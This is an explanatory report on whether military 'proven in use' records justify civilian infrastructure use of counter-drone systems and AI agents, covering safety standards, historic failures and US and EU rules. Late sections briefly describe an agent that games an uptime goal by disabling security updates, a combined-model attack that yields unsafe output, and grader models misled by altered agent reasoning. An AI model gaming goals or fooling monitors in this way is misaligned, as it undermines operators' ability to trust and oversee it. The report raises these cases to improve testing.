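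In its Generic Letter 89-02 of 1989, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a plant should not rely on a performance record alone unless it draws on industry-wide data that apply directly to the part's critical characteristics and intended use. An audit must also have confirmed that the manufacturer controls changes to the design, process and materials.

The same issue has come up with reactor software. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalled studying a company's argument on the commission's behalf between 2008 and 2010. The company argued that its software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for decades without a failure. Under the 1989 letter's conditions, those decades would count only if the software had done a comparable job and its maker had controlled every change.

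A waterworks could apply the nuclear method to a jammer. One critical characteristic would be the power the jammer emits on aircraft frequencies, which a laboratory can measure before anyone switches it on at the site.

### Why version and use have to match

The rules for proven-in-use claims, service history and commercial parts all call for the same version, a similar use, complete failure records and enough experience. The restricted category, by contrast, sets no minimum number of hours and relies on limits on where and how the aircraft flies.

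*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives a very similar list mathematically. It models software as a machine that always gives the same output for the same sequence of inputs. The software's faults are present from the start, and it fails when a sequence of inputs reaches one. If inputs arrive at random in a stable mix, and each fault is rarely triggered, failures occur at a constant average rate, so the past rate predicts the future one. A new environment changes the mix of inputs, and a bug fix changes the faults. Schäbe and Braband therefore conclude that a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component.

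A saboteur chooses inputs deliberately, so a long record of ordinary operation is weak evidence of how a system would respond to an attack. IEC 61508 leaves most of the protection against malicious acts to separate security standards.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, invented a case to show the danger of letting an assessor judge whether a system and its new use are similar enough to those on record. A temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. This exceeds the 300,000 hours needed to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours, the limit for SIL 1. The supplier keeps the same software but replaces some discontinued chips with new ones that have passed extensive checks. The sensor then goes to a plant where extreme heat, previously a rare emergency, occurs for a few hours every day.

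The new chips send more error signals in the heat, sometimes four at once, and the software's error log overflows. In the old plants, extreme heat had always led to a shutdown, and the restart cleared the log before it could fill. In the new plant, the sensor fails about once every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows less than one failure every ten years. The heat was within the sensor's specification, so comparing specifications would not have revealed the problem.

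### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. According to the inquiry board's report of that July, engineers had reused the software in the rocket's motion-sensing unit from Ariane 4. One calculation converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. The value had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value became too large and the unit shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had failed a moment earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and steered the rocket off course.

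Engineers had met the same-version condition by deliberately leaving working software unchanged, but they hadn't met the similar-use condition. The unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's flight path, and full-system simulations used a simulated unit in place of the real one, partly because engineers considered the real one already qualified. The board found that a ground test with the new flight path would have exposed the fault, which occurred in a calculation that wasn't needed after Ariane 5 had lifted off.

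Ariane 4 also had too few flight hours to support a statistical claim. It flew 116 times, and many of those flights came after the accident. If each flight lasted an hour, as Schäbe and Braband assume, the total is 116 hours, while SIL 1 requires 300,000. More Ariane 4 flights would have added hours, but they wouldn't have shown what would happen on Ariane 5's flight path.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

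On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. According to GAO's 1992 report, the Army had designed the Patriot for use against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe. It intended the batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at one location. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

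Its computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million counts:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

By then, the area the radar searched for the missile had shifted 687 metres from the correct position. GAO calculated that after about 20 hours the shift would already be large enough for the radar to lose a target.

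The Army had not met the condition of similar use, because it ran the battery much longer than intended and against faster targets. It also acted too late on a record of failure. The Army learned from Israeli data on 11 February that accuracy declined after eight hours of continuous running, but officials assumed that other users didn't run their batteries that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long" run times without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

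A total of operating hours could have hidden this fault. Analog Devices asks whether 1,000 items running for 1,000 hours are equivalent to one item running for a million, and they would not have been for the Patriot. If 1,000 batteries each ran for eight hours and then restarted, they would log 8,000 hours, but none would run for the 20 hours without a restart at which the fault becomes serious.

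Counter-drone equipment that soldiers move and restart every day may later run for months without a restart beside a reservoir. The buyer therefore needs to know the longest time it has run continuously, as well as its total hours of use. Testers can easily get the missing evidence by leaving the system on for several weeks and comparing its clock, tracks and response times with those on the first day.

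### Can a retrained model meet the conditions?

Retraining makes it hard to keep one version in use long enough to accumulate the required hours. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that engineers can't trace the effects of retraining to particular parts of a model, so they have to validate the whole system again. If a supplier retrains its drone classifier every month, even 100 systems running day and night would give each version only about 73,000 hours of use. Reaching 300,000 hours in a month would take more than 400 systems, and those hours would support only a SIL 1 claim about a version that was about to be replaced.

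The buyer could freeze the model to preserve its record, but it may then fail to recognise next year's drones. Another option is to give an updated model partial credit for the old model's record. Salako and Muhammad limit their own results to periods without significant software updates or changes of environment, but they point to statistical methods for carrying evidence across such a change. Some of these methods require reason to believe that the change was an improvement. A supplier using those methods would need to test the old and new models on the same data, including the harmless objects that the old one handled correctly.

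Similar use is harder to establish because nobody can list every input a camera or radar might receive. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification for reusing existing software, warns that "proven in use" may be difficult to demonstrate when inputs are analogue data or a clock signal. Sensor readings often begin as analogue signals, and the Patriot illustrates the problem with clocks. The specification also requires a description of the previous use and covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508 will incorporate these software rules and extend them to SIL 3 and SIL 4.

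A 2025 draft of the new edition's general part, on the website of the British standards body BSI, also divides AI software into technology classes. The draft alone covers class I software, but class II also requires a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft refers to a 2024 technical report, in which class I is roughly the AI that existing safety standards can handle, while class II needs additional methods. A neural network that classifies drones would probably fall outside class I, so meeting the ordinary proven-in-use rules might not be enough.

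In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 to extend its existing car safety standards to AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus from how engineers write the software to the data and tools behind it. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should base safety requirements partly on a definition of the possible inputs and on weaknesses found in operation. A military log could show such weaknesses. For example, if soldiers recorded that the system mistook herons for drones, the waterworks could add herons to its own tests.

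ISO/PAS 8800 has limits that would also matter outside cars. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that the standard assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. A waterworks would likewise have to turn the acceptable risk to its neighbours and passing aircraft into error rates for a classifier before it could judge the classifier's record. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

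UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses a safety case and calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case's assumptions still hold during operation. Suppose the safety case for a counter-drone system at a military base assumes that most of the objects it tracks are hostile. If the system moved to a waterworks, an indicator that counted hostile and harmless objects would show within days that the assumption was false there. The waterworks would then need a new safety argument, although the earlier record would still be accurate for the base.

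### How much credit to give

Buyers give credit for a sound record of use mainly to save the time and money it would take to produce the same evidence again. Morikawa and Matsubara describe five ways to make a machine-learning component acceptable under safety standards. They list only one, "proven in use", as supporting both the component's development process and its output. A record of real operation can also reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss, especially if it comes from many different users.

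Refusing credit for past use can even favour products with worse evidence. In Ladkin's continuing example, the sensor's supplier corrects the software and collects another half a million hours of excellent records. A new customer needs SIL 2, which requires ten times as much experience as SIL 1, so an honest supplier would tell the customer to come back in two or three years. The customer instead buys from a competitor that keeps poorer records but has followed the standard's development process, and the assessor approves the purchase. A waterworks could do the same if it rejected a well-documented military system and bought a civilian one with a certificate but hardly any operating history.

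The case against credit is strongest when a record is long but couldn't have revealed the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. They describe one measure of the difference:

weight = (T − F) ÷ (T + F)

T is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and F is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A weight near 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim, and a weight of 0 means it gives no support. They generally advise rough judgements rather than exact numbers, but a hypothetical calculation shows why the same military record can support some claims more strongly than others.

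Suppose a counter-drone system's receiver kept accurate time through a year of jamming. If a robust receiver had a 90% chance of doing so and a fragile one had a 10% chance, the weight is 0.8. The waterworks could reasonably accept that result for the same receiver and the same kind of jamming. The log also shows no harm to air ambulances, but none flew near the base. A dangerous system would have produced the same log as a safe one, so T and F are both 1 and the weight is zero. Another ten years at that base would leave the weight at zero unless air ambulances started flying there.

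## What do current rules require at civilian sites, and who can see the evidence?

The standards for factories, aircraft and nuclear plants allow credit for past use only if the new use resembles the old. The main American rule for counter-drone systems at civilian sites contains much less about a system's past record, though it is strict about radio interference. Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act in December 2025 to let state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies stop drones themselves, which only a few federal agencies could lawfully do before. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice jointly issued the detailed rule, *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement*, which took effect on 1 July 2026, two months before public comments closed.

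### Who may switch on the jammer

The rule gives these powers to police and prison staff, not to site owners. Anyone who activates a jammer must work for the police or prison agency, hold a certificate from the FBI's training centre and have a drone pilot's licence. The training course takes two weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement Can Take* (2026) explains that private security contractors may maintain the equipment but may not operate it or decide that a drone is a threat. The night guard in the earlier examples could therefore watch the sensors and call the police, but could not lawfully turn on the jammer unless the waterworks had its own police force.

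This makes some military results less useful. An army crew is usually beside its equipment, while a police officer may have to drive to the reservoir. If a drone needs two minutes to reach the pumps and the officer needs ten, the jammer's success rate on a test range hardly matters. A police force could post an officer at the site under a standing plan, which can run for up to 365 days at a time under the rule. But an FBI official told a webinar that a programme for stopping drones often costs about $500,000, and the bureau expects most agencies to only detect them.

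The rule also excludes fully automatic defence. A certified officer must judge in real time that the drone is a credible threat, and must personally give the command to stop it. Parsons says DroneArmor can identify a target and act on its own, but a test in that mode would cover a use that local police aren't allowed. Federal agencies follow separate policies, so this limit doesn't apply to DroneArmor's use on the border.

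### Credit for a federal record

Police may use only equipment covered by both the Authorized Technologies List, which names types of equipment, and the Authorized Systems List, which names products by make, model and hardware version and gives any restrictions on their use. Six federal bodies maintain both lists, including the Pentagon, the Department of Transportation (with the FAA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio.

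The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) says the agencies will fill the systems list by "drawing first on systems with existing Federal operational deployment". Those systems must also have a history of coordination between agencies, and federal agencies must have assessed and approved them for operational use. In July, ASIS International reported that the list held 21 systems from seven vendors, all in federal use, but did not say how many came from the armed forces.

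Unlike the industrial standards on proven-in-use claims, the counter-drone rule sets no minimum for operating hours, failure records or similarity of use. It leaves the listing criteria to the agencies, which may well ask for all three, but readers can't tell from the rule whether they do.

Some federal records should be better evidence for a waterworks than any battlefield data. During the 2026 football World Cup, federal agencies detected more than 1,600 unauthorised drones around the 11 American host cities and seized over 700, according to DroneXL (2026). They arrested a dozen people, fewer than two for every 100 drones seized. Officials say they spoke to nearly every operator whose drone they seized, so they have accounts of who was flying and why, which sensor logs usually lack. Arrests are an imperfect measure of hostile intent, but the figures suggest that most of these pilots were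 careless. The figures don't give a false-alarm rate because they leave out the birds and lawful drones that the equipment flagged.

### What needs a new evaluation

Before a product that emits radio energy can go on the systems list, the agencies must evaluate its effect on the radio spectrum. The rule's *Authorized technologies* section requires them to consider interference with civilian users, compatibility with federal users and interference with aviation safety systems. A military test of how far away a jammer can stop a drone would cover none of these, so the evaluation provides the kind of new evidence that a move to civilian use requires.

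The evaluation covers the product, but a jammer's effect also depends on its distance from the nearest phone mast or flight path. For each operation, police must therefore write a plan that describes the equipment's settings, nearby air traffic and possible effects on aviation, and a senior official of the police force signs it. Federal agencies receive the plan and coordinate radio use and airspace, but under the rule their review "does not constitute approval or disapproval". If police wrongly assume in the plan that a test result from the desert will hold beside a hospital's landing pad, a federal reviewer might notice, but the police force is responsible for the plan under the rule.

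The spectrum evaluation also does not measure whether a system can tell a drone from a bird, or a saboteur from a surveyor, so the rule relies on the officer's judgement. Before disabling a drone, the officer must consider falling debris, disrupted communications and danger to aircraft, and must not act if the likely harm exceeds the threat. This is close to the standard of harm that a civilian safety claim needs, but an officer can apply it properly only with data on what each type of drone does after it loses its link.

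The rule is harder to apply to software changes. The agencies must renew an evaluation after a change that may alter a system's radio characteristics, capabilities, functions or assessed configuration. They need not renew it after a minor update that leaves those properties and the system's performance unchanged. A retrained drone classifier may fit neither provision. It has the same function, so the renewal requirement may not apply. But it makes different mistakes, so the exemption for minor updates doesn't clearly apply either.

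Police must coordinate again with the FAA and the FCC only if an update materially changes the system's emissions or another factor that may affect aviation safety. An update that made the system mistake more surveyors' drones for attackers might not meet that test. The plan for each site must record the software version, so a careful police force could notice that it was no longer running the version on which the federal record is based.

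The agencies can also suspend a product in an emergency, on grounds that include a critical safety defect, a cybersecurity weakness and radio emissions that differ materially from those evaluated. Police must then stop using the product at once. Because someone must notice the fault first, the reporting duties matter as much as the power to suspend. Police must report each use of force or jamming within 48 hours, including any unintended consequences, and every six months must report on all their counter-drone operations, including those in which they stopped nothing. After a few years, these reports could supply the counts missing from a total of drones shot down.

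### Equipment that the lists miss

Until the agencies have listed products for a type of technology, police may use any product of that type. The operator must hold the certificate for that technology and take the manufacturer's training on the product. The earlier *Domestic Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) would have limited detection equipment to products that the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Justice had tested.

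The exception is narrower for jammers because the FCC's order authorises only products on the systems list. An unlisted jammer would need separate permission from the FCC. A passive receiver that decodes a drone's control signals wouldn't, because it emits nothing.

A larger gap is that the rule and its lists don't cover detection by radar, camera or microphone, because police need no special legal authority to use these sensors. A Justice Department opinion in November 2026 confirmed that such tools generally don't break the surveillance laws, according to FedScoop's *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*. A waterworks can therefore buy a camera system with an AI classifier that no federal agency has evaluated under this rule. That may be acceptable if the camera only alerts a guard, but if an officer starts jamming because of its alarm, an unevaluated model has influenced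 an action that the rule otherwise controls closely.

### The radio regulator relies on other agencies' tests

The FCC's order of 2 July lets police transmit with listed systems anywhere in the country for 180 days, until around 29 December 2026, unless the commission renews it. The order sets aside rules in 18 parts of the FCC's code, to the extent necessary, and requires police to follow the restrictions on the systems list.

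In a companion order, the FCC removes the usual requirement that radio equipment go through its own authorisation process before sale. The FCC's reason is that federal agencies have already "tested and approved" everything on the lists. A civilian regulator is thus accepting earlier tests in place of its own, which is sensible if those tests checked the same things. The spectrum evaluation suggests that they did for listed products. But the order also refers to the technologies list, which names types of equipment, and approving a type doesn't mean that every product of that type has been tested.

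CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objected on 3 August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) summarises its case. CTIA says the orders replace an open process with a list whose interference standards nobody has specified. It wants police to notify affected networks, coordinate with them or get their approval before deploying a jammer, and the FCC to begin with a monitored pilot programme. It also argues that jammers shouldn't be on the list, because the Act gave police no exemption from the federal ban on deliberate interference. The FCC's wireless bureau had concluded that police who follow the federal programme share the government's immunity.

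CTIA has an interest in stricter rules because it represents companies whose networks a jammer might disrupt, but its request for a pilot program is still reasonable. A laboratory can measure what a jammer emits, but measuring how often officers choose the wrong settings, as the FAA says happened near Reagan National Airport, requires using jammers at real sites.

### The agreement of 9 November

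In November, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, Energy and Transportation announced an agreement on how to test and deploy counter-drone systems. They will share data and coordinate field tests, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* adds that developers and testers will consider the requirements and test data of the FAA, the FCC and the Department of Transportation.

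This could make military results much easier to reuse. If an army trial measured emissions on aircraft frequencies because the FAA had asked for it, a civilian buyer wouldn't need a second trial to get that evidence. But the word "consider" doesn't oblige anyone to meet a civilian requirement, so the effect may be small.

The FAA will also assess the safety of proposed systems quickly and share data about unsafe conditions. If it is still not satisfied, it can take protective measures, such as restricting airspace. The public announcement does not mention a power to refuse a system. Closing airspace protects aircraft from a laser or jammer, but the closure over El Paso also diverted medical flights.

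An FAA official told Reuters that the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate deployments and could clear some systems for police within 24 hours, according to UA.News' *US accelerates counter-drone system deployment*. A day may be enough to check a familiar jammer at a familiar stadium, but it is probably too short to assess a new system at a new site unless the product's earlier tests had already recorded the information the assessment needs.

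### Rules written for AI

The counter-drone lists sort equipment by what it does with radio signals, whether or not it contains AI. US rules on AI in government instead classify AI by the consequences of the decisions it informs. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which defined "high-impact" AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumed that AI used in safety-critical functions of dams and power grids would qualify.

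The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems. Before using a system, they had to assess its likely impact and test it in a way that reflected the outcomes expected in practice. Once it was in use, they had to monitor it and keep suitable human oversight. An agency without access to the model or its data could test the system by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. This matters for military equipment because a supplier may be unable or unwilling to release the original data.

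The memorandum exempted AI in national security systems, so a military system might never have undergone these tests. The duty to test would begin when a civilian agency took over the system for a high-impact use. The memorandum also applied only to federal agencies. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams, would have to test an AI controller before using it, but the memorandum would require nothing of a city waterworks that installed the same controller.

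The European Union's AI Act applies to private operators too. It excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But according to its preamble, a military system comes under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, law enforcement or public security purposes, and whoever does so should make sure that it complies. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. If an army's classifier were moved to a French power station, its earlier military use would not by itself exempt it.

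The Act's requirements then depend on what the system is used for. "High-risk" uses include safety components in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. The preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A counter-drone system at a substation seems to fit that description, although its maker could argue that it guards the site and takes no part in managing the supply. A government might also call the protection of power stations a national security purpose, which would put the system outside the Act if it had no other purpose.

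If the system is high-risk, the maker must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The training and test data must also take account of the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system. This comes close to legally requiring makers to address the transport problem, since it would be hard to justify using a classifier beside a river in Lyon if it had been trained only on a desert range. A buyer who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the maker's duties. For infrastructure, though, makers generally assess their own compliance and register the system with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database.

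These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets 2 December 2027 as the latest start date for these uses. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so whether a French utility can demand this evidence may depend on when it bought the system.

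Rules for utilities require less. American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks every five years, including sabotage and weaknesses in their automated systems. Operators of the most important grid control systems must test changes before they go live, mainly to confirm that cybersecurity protections still work. Neither rule sets an error rate for a drone classifier, but operators can use these assessments and tests to record the military evidence for a system and the assumptions behind its use at the site.

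### Who can see the results

Both American lists are on an FBI portal. The FCC's order says accounts are available to people who work in criminal justice, intelligence or the armed forces. Police who protect a waterworks can therefore look up a jammer, but its manager generally can't. Even the police may learn only that the product is listed and how its use is restricted, because the rule doesn't require the list to include test results.

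This secrecy has left outsiders unsure which technologies were approved, which anyone with an account could check in minutes. ASIS International reported that they included both wide-band jamming and jamming aimed at particular signals. But DroneXL reported in September that the departments expected to begin with equipment that intercepts a drone's control link and equipment that takes over the drone.

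The airport managers' trade association, AAAE (2026), also urged the two departments to explain the standards they use to evaluate systems and to make sure that the systems don't disrupt airports. The text of the November agreement remains unpublished. When DefenseScoop asked for it, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had "nothing further to add" (*Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). Even for the White Sands laser assessment, the public has seen only a conclusion, without figures.

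Government sites have better access to test evidence. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has agreed to exchange counter-drone test data with the Pentagon's task force, partly to avoid duplicate testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NNSA, JIATF-401 Expand Counter-UAS Collaboration*. In March 2026 the task force adopted common test guidelines with standard data requirements, which should make results from different trials easier to combine. A private power company faces some of the same threats as a weapons laboratory, but the agreement gives it no access to the data.

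Some of this secrecy is justified. From a report that a sensor misses drones in dense radio traffic, or fails to recognise a particular make, a saboteur would learn when to fly and which drone to buy. Suppliers might also be less willing to enter difficult tests if the results were published.

Because the army's detailed counts are secret, the waterworks can't recalculate the results for its own site, so it has to either trust the conclusion or repeat the work.

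Some results could be released at much less risk than others. A saboteur learns a great deal from a table of missed drones, but very little from where debris landed or the distance at which a jammer disturbs an air ambulance's navigation, which are the results neighbours and pilots need most. Detection tables could go to a security-cleared engineer who advises the utility, as long as the engineer can tell the manager which claims they support. If the engineer could say only that "the data are satisfactory", the manager would learn no more than from the list.

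### What a buyer can make of "battle-proven"

Sellers face no such restraint in their advertising. Dedrone's phrase "battle-proven" could describe a system that worked once or ten thousand times. The phrase also gives no date, which matters because drones change. Idan reports in *The next drone threat won't look like the last*, an article for police buyers that features equipment from Wrap Technologies, that fibre-optic drones make up 30% to 50% of the drones in some Ukrainian front-line units. These drones trail a thin cable and send no radio signal, so a radio detector with an excellent record from before 2024 could miss every one. A hobbyist near a reservoir is still far more likely to fly an ordinary radio-controlled model, for which the older record may be more relevant.

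The same article describes Wrap's product as "designed to operate across the full spectrum of modern drone threats", which states an intention but reports no result. The table compares these descriptions with official ones.

| Description | What a buyer can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Battle-proven" | Whether a named armed force used the product, if it will confirm this | Software version, dates, failures and harm to others |
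| "Designed to operate" against all threats | Which sensors the product has | Whether it has ever met the claim |
| On the Authorized Systems List | Whether it is listed, by asking the local police | The listing standards and the test results |
| FAA found no undue risk | That the FAA reached this conclusion | The distances, settings and level of risk |

A listing deserves more trust than an advertisement because several agencies had to agree to it, and one of their tasks was to look for interference. But the agencies checked what mattered to them, which may not include what the buyer needs to know.

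A buyer who can't see earlier test results may be able to pay for new tests. An FCC ruling of 2 July lets companies and laboratories test jammers intended for federal or police use if they obtain an experimental licence, control both the jammer and the equipment it jams, and cause no harmful interference to others. A laboratory working for the police force that guards the waterworks could therefore run small-scale tests to check a supplier's figures for range and emissions. CTIA disputes this ruling too, citing a federal appeals court decision that the ban on interference covers even a licensee's own signals.

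## Does the answer differ for AI agents and software inside control systems?

A counter-drone system guards a waterworks from outside, and if it fails, the pumps usually keep running, whereas software inside the control network can stop them. AI agents increasingly operate in both defence and critical infrastructure, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies. Most of these agents run on language models, which the Pentagon's manual on testing AI does not cover.

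A military test usually supports a weaker claim about an AI agent than about a radar or a jammer, because the agent chooses its own steps and can change after the test. But a waterworks has an advantage over an army, because its engineers know the safe limits of pressure, flow and chemical dose and can block a command that exceeds them before it reaches a pump.

### Physical processes, old equipment and strict timing

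Operational technology is the engineering term for computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers often sort a site's computers and equipment into levels from 0 to 5, using a scheme called the Purdue Model. Sensors and valves are at level 0, their controllers at level 1, and the systems that supervise them at levels 2 and 3. Levels 4 and 5 are ordinary business networks.

The main official guidance on AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, wrote with eight partner agencies. The guidance places most language models at levels 4 and 5, and simpler predictive models at levels 0 to 3. A military headquarters network, with its messages, maps and databases, has more in common with a utility's offices than with its pump controllers.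 An agent's good results on a headquarters network are therefore better evidence of how it would perform in the offices than of how it would perform in the control systems.

Control networks also contain much older equipment. CISA notes that many of these machines lack standard data formats and computing power, which makes it harder to supply an AI system with usable data. Timing requirements are also stricter, especially if the AI takes part in the control process. An agent that takes five seconds to respond can sort suspicious emails, but it is too slow to replace a relay that must cut off an electrical fault within a fraction of a second.

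The largest difference for a defence agent is what happens when it disconnects a suspect device. On an office network, isolating an infected laptop may cost someone an afternoon's work. On a grid, isolating a controller could leave operators unable to see or operate a substation. According to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), responders also struggle to remove a device from the grid to find out what an attacker did to it. (DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency.)

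If an army scores a defence agent by how fast it isolates infected machines, an agent that disconnects everything suspicious would do well but could be dangerous at a power company. The score would be useful to the company only if the testers had also recorded which services each disconnection interrupted.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

An agent might not behave as it did in the test, even on a network that resembled the army's. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 military test practices and identified eight assumptions that testers make about a system. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight. The paper groups the assumptions under specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability. Its examples come from military command, but each has a close counterpart at a waterworks.

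Specifiability is the assumption that testers can describe in advance what the system may do, what inputs it will receive, and which tools and other systems it will use. If they can, they can sort the possibilities into classes and test one case from each. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to reassign two military units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas, and the other protects the main attack, which is due to start in an hour. Both proposals are "reassign a unit", so a tester might try only the harmless one and assume that it represents the other. Similarly, "close a valve" at a waterworks could mean cutting off the water to a garden tap or to a hospital.

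Stability also covers three assumptions: that repeated trials give comparable results, that evidence stays valid until someone changes the system, and that the system's objective stays the same. The paper describes an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent also passes on its own guesses without separating them from observations. These stored guesses affect its later behaviour, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. An agent at a waterworks might likewise record that a pressure sensor reads too high and keep correcting for it after a technician replaces the sensor.

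Composability is the assumption that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. In the paper's example, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound alone, but the plans are based on different positions and timetables for the same forces. Two agents at a waterworks could make a similar mistake if one scheduled a pump for repair on the night the other needed it to fill the reservoir.

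An experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, gives this concern some support. An attacker who combined two language models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. Good individual scores for two models therefore can't establish that the combination is safe. Because the attacker combined the models deliberately, the figures don't measure how often a utility's own team of agents would fail.

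Supervisability is the assumption that a human operator understands the system well enough, and has enough time and authority, to prevent harm. The paper describes an officer who approves a steady stream of recommendations for moving units. The approval rate may rise because the recommendations are improving or because the officer has stopped checking them. A waterworks would therefore learn very little from a report that soldiers approved 98% of an agent's recommendations unless it also recorded which ones they rejected and why.

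### Narrower claims that can still hold

Richard and colleagues propose replacing the broad claim that an agent is safe with ten narrower claims, which they think can hold if the test methods mature. The ten claims cover the first three groups of assumptions but not supervisability, because that would require studies of human operators, which are outside their review.

One claim limits the agent to a stated role and setting. A waterworks, for example, could use it only to draft the next day's pumping schedule for one reservoir, with data from a fixed list of sensors. The authors warn that such limits are hard to set in military command, where an opponent keeps changing the situation. A waterworks has a more predictable routine, so its engineers should find the limits easier to write down, at least for ordinary operation.

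Another claim concerns the agent's steps as well as its final result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The uptime figure would look excellent, so testers would find the problem only by examining the agent's actions.

Reading every action takes a long time, so testers may use a second model to grade the actions. That model needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues, who changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions. This raised some graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

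The most useful claim for a control system is probably that a separate program checks important commands before they take effect. The program could block commands to close both inlet valves at once or to set the chlorine dose above a fixed limit. Engineers can test this program, or sometimes prove it correct, without predicting everything the agent might propose. But the rules have to be specific, because nobody can prove that an agent will "keep the town safely supplied". A command can also stay within every limit and still be a bad decision.

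Testers can also repeat a task with the same model, tools and starting memory to measure how much the agent's behaviour varies. Small error rates add up in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. The errors may well not be independent, because an early mistake changes the information available for later steps, so testers need to measure error rates on complete tasks.

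A military record could support several of these claims if the waterworks kept the same model, tools and memory settings. But the waterworks would have to connect the agent to different sensors and databases, and this new configuration would need testing.

### The grid exercises on Plum Island

DARPA has funded tests designed for civilian infrastructure, which avoids part of this problem. In 2016 it began RADICS, a programme to help utilities restart a power grid during a cyberattack. The hardest case is a "black start", in which operators must restore power without any supply from the surrounding grid. One power source restarts one utility, which supplies the next, until the whole grid is running again.

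E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* describes an exercise with seven DARPA-funded projects on live 13.2-kilovolt equipment. It took place on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, where a mistake couldn't black out the public grid. Researchers from the University of Illinois built small working substations with common equipment in configurations that real utilities use.

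The programme held seven exercises between 2017 and 2020. The first two took place in laboratories, and the third was a smaller exercise on the island, according to Defense One (2018). In the fourth, grid operators tried to restore power while a team of researchers protected their work and another team attacked it. By the end, the test grid represented three separate utilities, which had to coordinate to supply one another.

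Moving the tools from the laboratory to the island exposed weaknesses. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, said some tools relied on assumptions that "likely wouldn't hold in a real grid restoration emergency" (University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*). One project used machine learning to detect unusual software on a controller from the controller's faint radio signals. At its first exercise, the sensor was not rugged enough for field conditions or tuned well enough to give reliable alerts during an attack. DARPA reported that after several more exercises, the team had a rugged and reliable version.

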